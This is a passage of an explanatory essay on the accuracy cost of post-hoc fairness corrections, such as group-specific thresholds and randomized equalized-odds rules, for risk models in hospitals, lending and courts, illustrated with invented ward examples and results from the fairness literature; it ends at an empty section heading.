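# The accuracy cost of post-hoc fairness corrections, and when they are unethical in healthcare and criminal justice

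## What a post-hoc correction is and why some call it unethical

A post-hoc correction, also called post-processing, changes the scores or decisions of a finished prediction model, without retraining it, so that the model meets some standard of fairness between groups such as men and women or Black and white patients. Most often it gives each group its own cut-off score for action. Hospitals, lenders and courts use models to estimate what will happen to a person, and these models can make more mistakes, or different ones, for some groups than for others. Correcting the output narrows those gaps, but it can also make the model less accurate. In medicine or criminal justice, a mistake may mean an untreated illness or a needless stay in jail. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, called some of these corrections ethically unjustifiable in clinical work.

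### Scores, thresholds and errors

Doctors treating a feverish patient may have to decide whether to start antibiotics before the lab results arrive. A model might give the patient a risk score of 0.35, meaning an estimated 35% chance of a bloodstream infection. The hospital must then choose a threshold, the score at or above which it treats. This patient would get antibiotics if the threshold were 0.30 but not if it were 0.40.

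A risk threshold implies a judgement about how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary intervention. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating diagnostic tests, gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy for prostate cancer at a risk of 20% but not at any lower risk. The odds at 20% are one to four, so he counts a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same arithmetic, a hospital that treats at 30% counts a missed infection as a little over twice as bad as a needless course of antibiotics. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that thresholds should come from this sort of medical reasoning and not from choosing the value that maximizes a statistic. Doctors can still disagree widely. For the choice between conservative and advanced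 surgery on an ovarian tumor, discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%.

Two rates describe how a threshold performs. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome (here, infection) whom the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags. Some authors use the false negative rate, which is one minus the true positive rate. Both the true and false positive rates depend on how risk is spread through a group, and so does the base rate, which is the share of the group that has the outcome. A score has calibration within groups if, in every group, a share p of the people with a score of p have the outcome. For example, among 100 patients from either group with a score of 35%, about 35 should turn out to be infected.

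An invented example shows how these quantities relate. A ward has two groups of 1,000 patients. The scores take only three values and are perfectly calibrated in both groups, and the hospital treats everyone who scores 30% or above.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scored at 10%, 35% and 60% | 500, 300, 200 | 800, 100, 100 |
| Base rate | 27.5% | 17.5% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% |
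| True positive rate | 82% | 54% |
| False positive rate | 38% | 13% |

The hospital applies one rule to everybody, and a given score means the same thing in both groups. But an infected patient in group B is much less likely to get antibiotics than one in group A, because more of group B's infections occur in people who looked healthy.

### Four standards of parity

Group parity is the general aim of making some rate equal across groups. Write Y = 1 if the person has the outcome, Ŷ = 1 if the model flags the person, and G for the group. The standards in common use are then:

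- Demographic parity: the model flags every group at the same rate. P(Ŷ=1 | G=A) = P(Ŷ=1 | G=B).
- Equal opportunity: every group has the same true positive rate. P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, G=A) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, G=B).
- Predictive equality: every group has the same false positive rate. P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, G=A) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, G=B).
- Equalized odds: every group has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, G=A) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, G=B) for y = 0 and y = 1.

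The ward fails all four. Which failure matters most depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. In a hospital they usually get care, so a low true positive rate means that sick people go without it. In a bail hearing they may be detained, so a high false positive rate means jailing people who would have caused no harm.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity as replacements for demographic parity. They objected that demographic parity lets a lender choose carefully in one group and carelessly in another, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. They also objected that it rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ, because a model that flagged exactly the right people would flag the groups at different rates. Equalized odds always permits the perfect predictor.

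An imperfect predictor cannot satisfy both equalized odds and calibration when groups have different base rates. False alarm can be measured as the average score among uninfected patients, and missed risk as the average shortfall from 1 among infected patients. If a score is calibrated, missed risk equals false alarm multiplied by (1 − μ)/μ, where μ is the group's base rate. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) uses this relation to give a short proof of an impossibility result that others had already found. In the ward, the multiplier is about 2.6 for group A and 4.7 for group B, so the groups cannot match on both measures unless both are zero, which requires a perfect model. The dispute over COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool in American courts, involves the same conflict. A hospital can still keep calibrated scores and equalize one error rate in its decisions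 by acting on the scores differently in each group.

### Ways to intervene, and why institutions choose the last one

A developer can try to narrow such gaps at three stages, which *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review, calls pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by giving more weight to records from a group that has few. In-processing changes the training objective, so that the algorithm is optimized for accuracy subject to a limit on the gap in true or false positive rates between groups. Post-processing changes the algorithm's outputs without changing the training data or objective.

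The mildest post-hoc correction sets a separate threshold for each group and leaves the scores unchanged. A doctor still sees 35% for the feverish patient in either group, but the hospital may act on that score in one group and not in the other. Hardt and colleagues show that one fixed threshold per group is enough to reach equal opportunity if scores vary continuously.

Some corrections decide cases partly at random. The ward's scores are too coarse for fixed thresholds to equalize the two groups' true positive rates. If the hospital stops treating group A patients scored at 35%, the group's true positive rate drops from 82% to 44%, well below group B's 54%. To reach 54%, the hospital would have to treat everyone in group A scored at 60% and a randomly chosen share, about 28%, of those scored at 35%. Two patients with identical records could then receive different care. Equalized odds may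 require randomization even when scores are fine-grained. Plotting a group's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold gives a curve, and fixed thresholds can equalize both rates only where the two groups' curves cross. Hardt and colleagues address this with a method that can give a group two thresholds. It never flags people below the lower one, always flags those above the upper one, and flags those in between at random with a set probability.

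Other corrections change the scores themselves, so the doctor no longer sees the model's original estimates. The method of Pleiss and colleagues randomly selects members of the group for which the model errs less and replaces their scores with that group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because people picked at random have the outcome at the base rate on average. In the ward, infected patients have an average score of 41% in group A and 32% in group B, and closing that gap would require overwriting the scores of about two-thirds of group A. A patient the model had scored at 60% could then appear at 27.5%, the group's base rate, which is just under the threshold for antibiotics.

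Many institutions do not control the models they use, which gives them a practical reason to correct the outputs instead. Most American hospitals that use predictive models get at least some of them from the company that supplies their electronic records. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a study of models for opioid treatment, recommends reweighting the data or constraining the training when an organization can retrain the model, and adjusting thresholds when it cannot. *Empirical comparison of post-processing debiasing methods for machine learning classifiers in healthcare* gives privacy as another reason, since nobody has to hand over the original training records. *Equitable hospital length of stay prediction for patients with learning disabilities* makes much the same case for adjusting the thresholds of the model it presents.

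Low cost is another reason to use post-hoc corrections. In *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*, Mackin, Major and colleagues (2025) tested corrections on two models in the electronic records of NYC Health + Hospitals, one for acute asthma visits and one for unplanned readmissions. They also wrote up the procedure for hospitals with few resources. They counted a correction as successful if it brought gaps in the false negative rate below 5 percentage points, reduced accuracy by less than 10% and changed the rate of alerts by less than 20%. Group-specific thresholds met these criteria, but a method that reclassifies people near the threshold according to their group did not. The 10% limit is an ethical judgement as much as a technical one, because it fixes in advance how much accuracy the hospital may give up for parity.

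### The claim of 2018

Chen and colleagues made two statements about the ethics of such corrections, which differ in strength and scope. In the stronger one, in their introduction, they called post-hoc methods "based on randomizing predictions" "unjustifiable for ethical reasons" in clinical tasks such as severity scoring (grading how ill a patient is). They cited the methods of Hardt and colleagues and of Pleiss and colleagues as examples. They made the claim in one sentence and gave no argument for it. The claim covers only randomization in clinical tasks, so it does not apply to courts or to fixed group-specific thresholds, including those that Hardt and colleagues use for equal opportunity.

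They make the weaker statement at the start of their closing discussion, where they write that existing approaches to reducing discrimination from prediction errors "may be unethical or impractical" where accuracy is critical, as in healthcare and criminal justice. This claim is much broader, because "existing approaches" includes constraints during training as well as corrections afterwards. It is also much weaker, because it would hold even if a method were only impractical. Their objection here is to lost accuracy rather than to chance. They warn in the abstract that any increase in error "could have devastating consequences", and they would prefer that developers collect better data.

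The strong statement has no argument behind it. The most useful place to look for one is the paper by Pleiss and colleagues, who called their own method "fundamentally unsatisfactory" and expected most practitioners to object to coin tosses in health care or criminal justice. They complained that the method reaches equality by making predictions strictly worse for one group, and that it lets chance decide who within that group bears the loss. Only the second complaint concerns randomization. Pleiss and colleagues prove that any method that keeps calibration and equalizes the same error cost must make at least as many errors as theirs, so distributing the burden differently would not reduce the loss of accuracy. An objection to lotteries in medicine is therefore not by itself a reason to reject group-specific thresholds. Anyone who rejects them for losing accuracy has to show that they do.

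Researchers can measure whether a correction reduces accuracy. Whether it reduces accuracy more than fairness requires depends on how much accuracy other methods lose in reaching the same standard. Chen and colleagues, citing earlier theoretical work, say only that post-hoc correction may do worse than equally fair alternatives. The claim that imposing this loss is wrong is a moral one, and it could be false even if the loss is real and larger than fairness requires. Chen and colleagues also set aside historical bias in the outcome label, the recorded event that a model learns to predict. If the label is a poor measure of what matters, as an arrest may be of an offence, a loss of measured accuracy may not be a loss of anything valuable.

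### Three meanings of accuracy

In everyday use and in much of computer science, accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct (true positives plus true negatives, divided by everyone). It counts false positives and false negatives as equally bad. With a threshold of 30%, the hospital decides correctly for 675 of the 1,000 patients in group A. Raising the threshold to 50% increases that number to 765, but 105 infected patients no longer get antibiotics. Van Calster and colleagues warn against the measure for this reason. Unless the sensible threshold is 50%, a model with wrong probabilities can have higher accuracy than one with the right probabilities.

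Calibration is accuracy in a different sense, because it concerns the scores rather than the decisions based on them. Using group-specific thresholds doesn't affect calibration, but rewriting the scores may. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate how calibration can diverge from the share of correct decisions with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Among 894 women, 23% more had malignant tumors than the model had predicted. Recalibrating the scores improved the probabilities but lowered the share of correct decisions at a 10% threshold.

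Net benefit brings in the harms. It comes from decision curve analysis, a method that dates from 2006 according to Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. For n people and a threshold t,

Net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t).

The weight t/(1 − t) is the harm of acting unnecessarily relative to the benefit of acting when necessary. At a threshold of 10% it is one-ninth, so surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that treats a malignant tumor. At that threshold, ADNEX produced 414 true positives and 164 false positives among the 894 women, for a net benefit of 0.44. Advanced surgery for all of them would have yielded 0.43. ADNEX made the correct decision for 79% of the women, but that figure doesn't measure its small advantage over operating on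 everyone.

When the hospital raises its threshold and stops treating patients at 35% risk, net benefit in group A falls from 0.107 to 0.086. This calculation weights false positives at three-sevenths, as a 30% threshold implies. The share of correct decisions rises by nine percentage points, so a study that reported only that share would record an improvement. The formula works for bail decisions too, but a court would first have to state how many people it was willing to detain needlessly to prevent one offence.

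## How group-specific thresholds work and where accuracy is lost

A parity correction loses net benefit when it makes a hospital or court act on people whose risk is too low to justify it, or pass over people whose risk is high enough. The loss depends on how many such people there are and how far their risk is from the right threshold. In another invented ward, the scores again equal the true risks, and the hospital treats everyone whose risk is 30% or higher.

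| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 80%, 40% and 10% risk | 200, 300, 500 | 100, 200, 700 |
| Patients with an infection | 330 | 230 |
| Patients treated | 500 | 300 |
| True positive rate | 85% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 18% |

### Finding the best rule that satisfies parity

Hardt and colleagues define a derived predictor as a rule that uses only the model's output and the person's group, plus randomness if necessary. The rule can't use the measurements behind a score, such as temperature or blood count. An analyst needs past records of outputs, groups and outcomes to design the rule, but a hospital can then apply it knowing only a patient's score and group.

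Suppose first that the model's output is a bare yes or no. The rule then has two settings for each group: the chance of treating a patient whom the model flagged (q₁) and the chance of treating one whom it did not (q₀). If TPR and FPR are the model's own true and false positive rates in that group, the corrected rates are:

New TPR = q₁ × TPR + q₀ × (1 − TPR)

New FPR = q₁ × FPR + q₀ × (1 − FPR)

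On a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, each group's possible combinations of the two rates fill a four-sided region. Its corners represent treating nobody, treating everybody, following the model's recommendations, and doing the opposite of them. Hardt and colleagues prove that a derived predictor can reach every point in this region and none outside it.

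Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie where their regions overlap. Equal opportunity only requires them to be at the same height. Among qualifying solutions, the method picks the one with the lowest expected loss, given a cost for each kind of error. Because the rates are linear in the four settings (two per group) and the loss is linear in the rates, this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly and exactly.

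Numerical scores enlarge the region of achievable error rates. If the hospital chooses between two thresholds at random, it can reach any point on the straight line between those thresholds' points on the group's curve. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) still uses this geometry, working directly with each group's error rates inside the region the scores allow.

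If a false positive counts three-sevenths as much as a missed infection, the best way for the ward to satisfy equalized odds is to have a true positive rate of 71% and a false positive rate of 23% in both groups. The hospital achieves these rates in group A by treating every patient at 80% risk and a random 63% of those at 40%. In group B, it treats every patient at 40% risk or above and a random 6% of those at 10%.

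Under equalized odds, no group can do better than the group with the lowest ROC curve at the shared point. If the model predicts better for another group, the method moves that group below its own curve by deciding some cases at random. Under equal opportunity, each group can stay on its own curve, so random decisions are needed only when scores are coarse. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) accounts for coarse scores by defining threshold policies that randomize decisions at the cut-off.

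Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, show how the lottery works in American credit data with four racial groups. Hispanic applicants had the lowest curve at the shared point, so they faced a single threshold. In the other three groups, applicants with middling scores faced a lottery. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance of a loan. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both had a 50% chance, although the first was 6.6 times more likely to default.

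Small and colleagues replaced this flat lottery with one in which the chance rises with the score. The applicant who scored 49.5 became between 2.6 and 5.25 times more likely to get a loan than the one who scored 25, depending on the curve they used. Accuracy barely changed, because a group's accuracy depends only on its base rate, true positive rate and false positive rate. Two lotteries that give a group the same true and false positive rates are therefore equally accurate, however they distribute the chances within the group.

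### Why one threshold is best without a parity requirement

Suppose that acting on a person costs c, and that it averts a harm of size 1 if the person would otherwise have the outcome. For someone with probability p of the outcome, the expected gain from acting is p − c. Let d(X) be the chance that a rule acts on a person with characteristics X. The rule's expected utility per person is then

E[d(X)(p − c)].

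*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) applies this formula to bail, where c is the number of violent crimes that detaining one defendant must prevent, on average, to be worthwhile. A rule can set d(X) separately for each kind of person, so the best rule acts only on people with p at or above c. Group membership may help to estimate p, but it doesn't otherwise affect the decision. A patient at 35% risk stands to gain the same from antibiotics in either group.

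The formula equals net benefit multiplied by 1 − c. Acting on someone who has the outcome gains 1 − c, and acting on someone who doesn't loses c, so a false positive counts c/(1 − c) as much as a true positive.

Requiring demographic parity changes which decision rule has the highest utility. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues prove that the best rule then acts on everyone whose risk is above a threshold specific to their group. The same holds for predictive equality, although the thresholds differ from those for demographic parity. The proof assumes that risk varies continuously between 0 and 1, that the downside of acting is equally large for everyone, and that every averted harm counts equally.

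Demographic parity fixes the share of each group to flag, and the most useful way to meet that share is to flag the riskiest people in each group.

The argument for predictive equality is longer. A court might detain some low-risk defendants while releasing riskier ones from the same group. Suppose it instead released ten of the detained defendants, each with a 10% risk, and detained fifteen of the released ones, each with a 40% risk. On average, nine people in each set would have committed no crime, so the false positive rate would not change. The fifteen would have committed six crimes on average and the ten would have committed one, so the swap prevents five more crimes by detaining five more people, which is an improvement whenever c is below 1. The court can keep making such swaps until everyone it detains in the group is riskier than everyone it releases, which is a threshold rule.

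The thresholds do not move equally far from c. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, give a formula for demographic parity when the aim is the share of correct decisions, so that c is one half. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) states a more general version, again one half plus a shift. The same reasoning works for any c:

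Threshold for the group flagged more often = c + λ/π₁

Threshold for the group flagged less often = c − λ/π₂

Here π₁ and π₂ are the groups' shares of the population, and λ is the number that makes the two rates match. If one group is a tenth of the population, its threshold moves nine times as far as the other's. Changing the decision for one member of a small group shifts that group's rate more, so fewer decisions have to change to close the gap there. The smaller group's threshold therefore ends up further from the one that would serve its members best, whether the correction means they are treated more often or less.

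Moving a group's threshold away from c loses utility. Lowering it includes people for whom p − c is negative, and raising it leaves out people for whom p − c is positive. The loss is the sum of |p − c| over everyone whose decision changes. Sakata and Fukuchi prove the equivalent result for the share of correct decisions. Relaxing a parity requirement recovers |2p − 1| for each person whose decision changes. Someone at 90% risk contributes 0.8, because flagging that person is right 90% of the time and not flagging them is right 10% of the time.

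Reclassifying people near the threshold therefore loses little accuracy. If risk is spread evenly around c, the loss grows with the square of the distance the threshold moves, so moving it half as far loses only a quarter as much. An institution that accepts a small remaining gap may avoid much of the loss. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues note that threshold rules remain best when parity only has to hold approximately.

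Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, extend the theorem to partial parity and many other fairness measures. They find that, of all possible rules based on the available information, the best apply fixed group-specific thresholds to true risk. In one of their examples, a model trained under a fairness constraint ended up with such thresholds even though it had no access to the group label. If scores already equal true risk, retraining cannot avoid the loss of accuracy under parity, because the standard itself causes it. The result covers standards that compare one quantity across groups, but equalized odds compares two and can therefore still require some decisions to be made at random.

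Wilms and Heitz show that under some of these other measures, the best rule for a group may be to act on people whose probability of the outcome is *below* a threshold. This can happen when the measure depends on how much people benefit from a decision, or when it requires that flagged people in every group have the outcome equally often. Benger and Ligett (2026) point out in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that even perfectly calibrated scores fail this last requirement once an institution applies a threshold to them. In the ward, 56% of the treated patients in group A have an infection, compared with 53% in group B.

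### Why a single threshold produces unequal rates

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023), Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues argue that enforcing parity can harm the groups it is supposed to protect. They prove that for almost every combination of continuous risk distributions, no utility-maximizing rule satisfies demographic parity or predictive equality. Even when two groups have equal base rates, a single threshold can flag them at different rates. Suppose 20% of people in each group have the outcome, but everyone in the first group has a 20% risk, while half of the second group has a 5% risk and the other half has a 35% risk. A threshold of 30% flags nobody in the first group and half of the second.

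Unequal error rates are weak evidence of unequal standards, a problem economists call inframarginality. A group's error rates depend on the risks of all its members, including those far from the threshold. Whether an institution holds everyone to the same standard depends only on how it treats people at the margin, where a slightly higher or lower risk would change the decision.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues illustrate the loss of accuracy with diabetes screening, using survey data on about 15,000 American adults. If doctors tested everyone with at least a 1.5% risk, they would test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans. To test 75% of each group, they would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lower it to 1% for White patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a worthwhile test, and some White patients would undergo one that is not worthwhile.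 Because tests are not scarce, neither group would benefit from the other's loss.

### Levelling up and levelling down

In the ward, equal opportunity means closing the gap between true positive rates of 85% and 70%. The hospital could raise group B's rate to 85% by treating more of its patients. It already treats everyone in group B whose risk is 40% or higher, so it would have to treat about 351 of the 700 patients at 10% risk. About 35 of them would have infections, and the other 316 would get antibiotics they don't need.

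The hospital could instead find fewer infections in group A. It could randomly choose about 126 of the 300 patients at 40% risk and leave them untreated, which would lower the rate to 70%. The hospital would miss 50 infections and spare 76 people needless treatment.

With each false positive weighted at three-sevenths, levelling up reduces net benefit across the ward by the equivalent of about 100 infections found, and levelling down reduces it by about 18. Meeting in the middle would reduce it more than levelling down all the way, so the optimizer chooses thresholds that result in fewer sick people being treated in group A and no change for group B. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) reports an experiment in which tightening a similar parity requirement also worsened the advantaged group's rate. The optimization doesn't account for critics' moral objections to levelling down,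 because equal opportunity concerns only the gap between the groups.

The optimizer does not always level down. Suppose the right threshold were 15% instead of 30%. The hospital would treat the same patients, since nobody's risk lies between the two, but needless treatment would count for much less. Levelling up would now produce a loss of about 21, and levelling down a loss of about 37. The two losses are equal at a threshold of roughly 18%. Whether a correction helps one group or harms the other may depend on the number an analyst enters for the relative weight of errors.

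The loss also depends on how detailed the model's output is. If the hospital had kept only the model's yes-or-no decisions, it could not single out the patients at 40% risk. It would have to withhold treatment at random from about 90 of the 500 flagged patients in group A, including about 36 at 80% risk, and the loss would be 33 instead of 18.

The cheapest rule depends on which standard the hospital adopts. Without a correction, the ward's net benefit is 286.

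| Standard | Cheapest way to meet it | Shared rate | Loss of net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Leave 126 of A's 40%-risk patients untreated | True positive rate 70% | 18 |
| Predictive equality | Leave 164 of them untreated | False positive rate 18% | 23 |
| Equalized odds | Leave 112 of them untreated and treat 40 of B's 10%-risk patients | True positive rate 71%, false positive rate 23% | 27 |
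| Demographic parity | Leave 200 of A's 40%-risk patients untreated | 30% of each group treated | 29 |

Hardt and colleagues compared three of these standards on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and found the same order. They imagined a lender who profits from borrowers with at least an 82% chance of avoiding default. Equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the maximum profit, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds lost more than twice as much profit as equal opportunity because the lender could no longer use the score's greater accuracy for white applicants.

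Hardt and colleagues see some merit in this loss of accuracy. A lender who loses money because a score works badly for one group has a reason to improve the score. The incentive is weaker in a hospital, where patients bear much of the loss. Hardt and colleagues also advise institutions to invest in better features and more data first, and to correct the output only when that is no longer an option.

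When capacity is limited, treatment withheld from one group becomes available to the other. Suppose the ward has exactly 800 courses of antibiotics, as many as the single threshold uses. To satisfy equal opportunity, the hospital would move about 93 courses from group A's patients at 40% risk to group B's patients at 10%. It would treat 37 fewer infections in group A and 9 more in group B. Courts that detain a fixed number of people face a similar tradeoff, and Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues estimate from Florida records that parity would then increase violent crime.

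### When a correction costs nothing or helps

In the credit data, a single threshold for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum profit. The lender could earn the remaining 0.7% by setting a separate threshold for each race, with no parity requirement, because the chance of default at a given score differed by race.

A single score threshold holds all groups to the same risk threshold only if the score is calibrated within each group. Suppose the ward's model halves group B's risks, so that patients with an 80% risk score 40% and those with a 40% risk score 20%. A score threshold of 30% now misses all 200 of group B's patients at 40% risk, and the group's true positive rate falls to 35%. Lowering group B's threshold to 15%, which corresponds to a true risk of 30%, returns the true positive rate to 70% and raises net benefit by 29.

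This correction improves care and narrows the gap in true positive rates between the groups from 50 percentage points to 15. Closing the last 15 points would reduce net benefit, because that part of the gap comes from real differences in how risk is distributed. The hospital can't tell from the true positive rates alone how much of the gap it can close before net benefit starts to fall. It also has to check how often patients with a given score turn out to be infected in each group.

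Asian patients have diabetes more often than White patients of similar age and body mass index, so a diabetes screening model that ignores race understates their risk and overstates that of White patients. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues calculate that a 1.5% threshold on such a model's scores corresponds to a true risk of 3% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. If a doctor has only the race-blind scores, and they are wrong by the same proportions at nearby values, thresholds of about 0.75% for Asian patients and 2.25% for White patients would hold everyone to a true risk of 1.5%. Demographic parity, with 75% of each group screened, would lower the true threshold for Asian patients only to 2.2%.

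The same problem arises with sex in the risk scores that courts use. In an earlier version of the paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) note that women typically go on to commit fewer violent crimes than men with similar criminal histories. A score that ignores sex can therefore overstate a woman's risk and lead judges to treat her too harshly. Wisconsin therefore uses separate risk tools for women and men. Setting a higher threshold for women on a shared score would have a similar effect.

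Such repairs depend on the outcome label. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same offences, a score calibrated for arrests may understate the risk that white defendants will offend. A lower threshold for white defendants could in principle correct this, but the court would need to know the size of the bias, which it cannot learn from arrest records alone. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues consider the problem less severe for serious crimes, because arrests for violent offences match victims' reports more closely.

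Changing a threshold also cannot add information that a score lacks. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues imagine a court that detains anyone at 30% risk or above, in a place where 20% of both Black and white defendants reoffend. The court sorts Black defendants into groups at 10%, 20% and 40% risk, but ignores white defendants' histories and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated, yet the court detains no white defendants, however dangerous. If it lowered their threshold to 20%, it would detain all of them. The court can only separate high-risk white defendants from the rest by using their histories.

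Finally, the right threshold may vary from person to person. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues mention a defendant who is the sole carer for her children. Detaining her does more harm than detaining most defendants, so a higher threshold for her increases utility. Similarly, a group of patients who suffer worse side effects from a drug should take it only if they have a higher risk of the condition it targets. Group-specific thresholds that reflect such differences lose no utility, but a parity requirement would produce them only by coincidence.

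## When correcting afterwards loses more accuracy than fairness requires

In the ward, the scores equalled the true risks, so no other method could have met the same fairness standard with a smaller loss of accuracy. Most models' scores only approximate the true risks, and some models give only a yes or a no. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case in which correcting the most accurate yes/no predictor leaves it wrong 50% of the time, although an equally fair predictor would be wrong only 10% of the time.

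### A correction that leaves only guesswork

A hospital with 2,000 patients, half of whom have an infection, can illustrate the construction. Group A includes 95% of the infected patients and group B includes 95% of the uninfected patients, so predicting infection from group membership alone would be right 95% of the time. A blood test is right 90% of the time in both groups.

| | Patients | Infected | Risk |
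|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive test | 860 | 855 | 99.4% |
| Group A, negative test | 140 | 95 | 67.9% |
| Group B, positive test | 140 | 45 | 32.1% |
| Group B, negative test | 860 | 5 | 0.6% |

A model trained to make as few errors as possible flags everyone whose risk is above 50%, which is all of group A and nobody in group B, whatever their test results. It misclassifies 100 patients, or 5%. Its true positive rate and false positive rate are both 100% in group A and both 0% in group B, which is the largest possible violation of equalized odds.

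Suppose the hospital now corrects the output with the method of Hardt and colleagues. The corrected rule can use only the model's answer and the patient's group, which here contain the same information. The hospital can flag a random share of each group, but it cannot tell which patients within a group are infected. Equalized odds requires it to flag the same share of both groups. Because half of all patients are infected, half of its decisions will be wrong whatever share it chooses.

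The hospital would have made far fewer errors by following the blood test and ignoring the groups. The test has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds, and it is wrong about only 200 patients. Equalized odds required raising this hospital's error only from 5% to 10%. The other 40 percentage points of error arose because the hospital corrected a model that did not use the test result. The gap would be wider if group membership matched the outcome 99% of the time and the test matched it 98% of the time. Following the test would then produce 2% error, and the corrected model would still be wrong half the time.

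The hospital could also avoid this loss without retraining. If the model reported the four risks in the table, the hospital could set a threshold of 80% for group A and 20% for group B, which would flag exactly the patients with positive tests. This is also a post-hoc correction, and no other rule that uses only group and test result and satisfies equalized odds makes fewer errors. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue for correcting scores instead of yes/no outputs.

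A second example from Woodworth and colleagues shows that correcting afterwards can lose more accuracy than fairness requires even when the model provides a score. Suppose the developer keeps the model very simple by allowing it only one input. Group membership gives the lowest squared error, a standard measure of how far scores are from outcomes. The model gives everyone in group A a score of 95% and everyone in group B a score of 5%. These scores are calibrated within each group, but they don't distinguish between members of the same group. The best equalized-odds correction gives everyone a score of 50%, for a squared error of 0.25. A one-input model that used the blood test would have a squared error of 0.09 and satisfy equalized odds without any correction. Woodworth and colleagues prove a similar result for models with a limit on the total size of their weights, which developers often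 impose to stop a model from fitting noise.

Both examples depend on group membership predicting the outcome better than anything else in the record, with base rates as far apart as 95% and 5%. In courts, group membership is a much weaker predictor. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) analyses 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the COMPAS tool had scored. Within two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were recorded as reoffending. A rule that predicted reoffending for every Black defendant and no white defendant would have been right about 55% of the time, so race is too weak a predictor to outweigh everything else in the record. Smaller losses of the same kind need less extreme conditions. In the ward, correcting yes/no decisions lost the equivalent of 33 infections found, compared with 18 when the hospital could use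 the scores. Experiments on real data are needed to show how often such losses occur in practice.

### When a correction is as good as any fair rule

Hardt and colleagues had already proved that correcting afterwards need not lose more accuracy than fairness requires if a hospital has the Bayes optimal score, which gives each person's true probability of the outcome given everything in the record. Some fair rule that uses only this score and the patient's group is then as accurate as any fair rule that uses the whole record. The result holds for equalized odds, equal opportunity and every other standard that depends only on groups, decisions and outcomes.

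The proof converts any fair rule into one that depends only on a patient's true risk and group. The new rule replaces the patient's record with that of a randomly chosen patient from the same group with the same true risk, then applies the old rule to that record. Patients with the same true risk are equally likely to be infected whatever else their records contain, so the swap doesn't change each group's true and false positive rates. The new rule is therefore exactly as fair and as accurate as the old one.

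No hospital has a Bayes optimal score, but one that comes close will do. Hardt and colleagues measure closeness separately for infected and uninfected patients in each group. For every possible threshold, they compare the share of these patients above it under the hospital's score with the share above it under the Bayes optimal score. The largest difference they find anywhere is the distance d. They prove that

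Loss of the corrected rule ≤ loss of the best fair rule + 2√2 × d.

If every error counts as 1 and the distance is 0.02, correcting the score afterwards gives an error rate at most 5.7 percentage points above that of the best fair rule. The two scores can differ for individual patients, as long as their distributions are similar within each of these categories. In the counterexamples, the distance is at least 0.9 and the bound is above 2, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1.

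The theorem and the counterexamples are therefore compatible. A correction made afterwards is nearly as good as any fair rule if it starts from a probability score and if people in the same group with the same score have about the same risk. The yes/no model fails the first condition. The one-input model fails only the second, because it gives the same 95% score to some patients whose risk is 99.4% and others whose risk is 67.9%.

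A hospital cannot check the second condition directly, because it doesn't know anyone's true risk. Globus-Harris and colleagues replace it with a weaker condition, multicalibration, which developers can meet with a realistic amount of data. A score is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within each group and also within the sets of patients that rival models would select. The one-input model fails this test when patients with positive blood tests are compared with those with negative ones. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that correcting a multicalibrated score yields a rule as accurate as the best fair model among those rivals. The guarantee covers only the rivals considered, and it assumes that the training data represent the population.

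Globus-Harris and colleagues' method also works when groups overlap, as race and sex do. Ten overlapping groups can form up to 1,024 combinations, each needing its own threshold, but the researchers show that ten numbers, one per group, are enough to determine all the thresholds. They advise developers to train for accuracy within groups and impose parity afterwards, so that an institution can tighten, relax or replace the fairness standard without training a new model.

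### Putting fairness into the training

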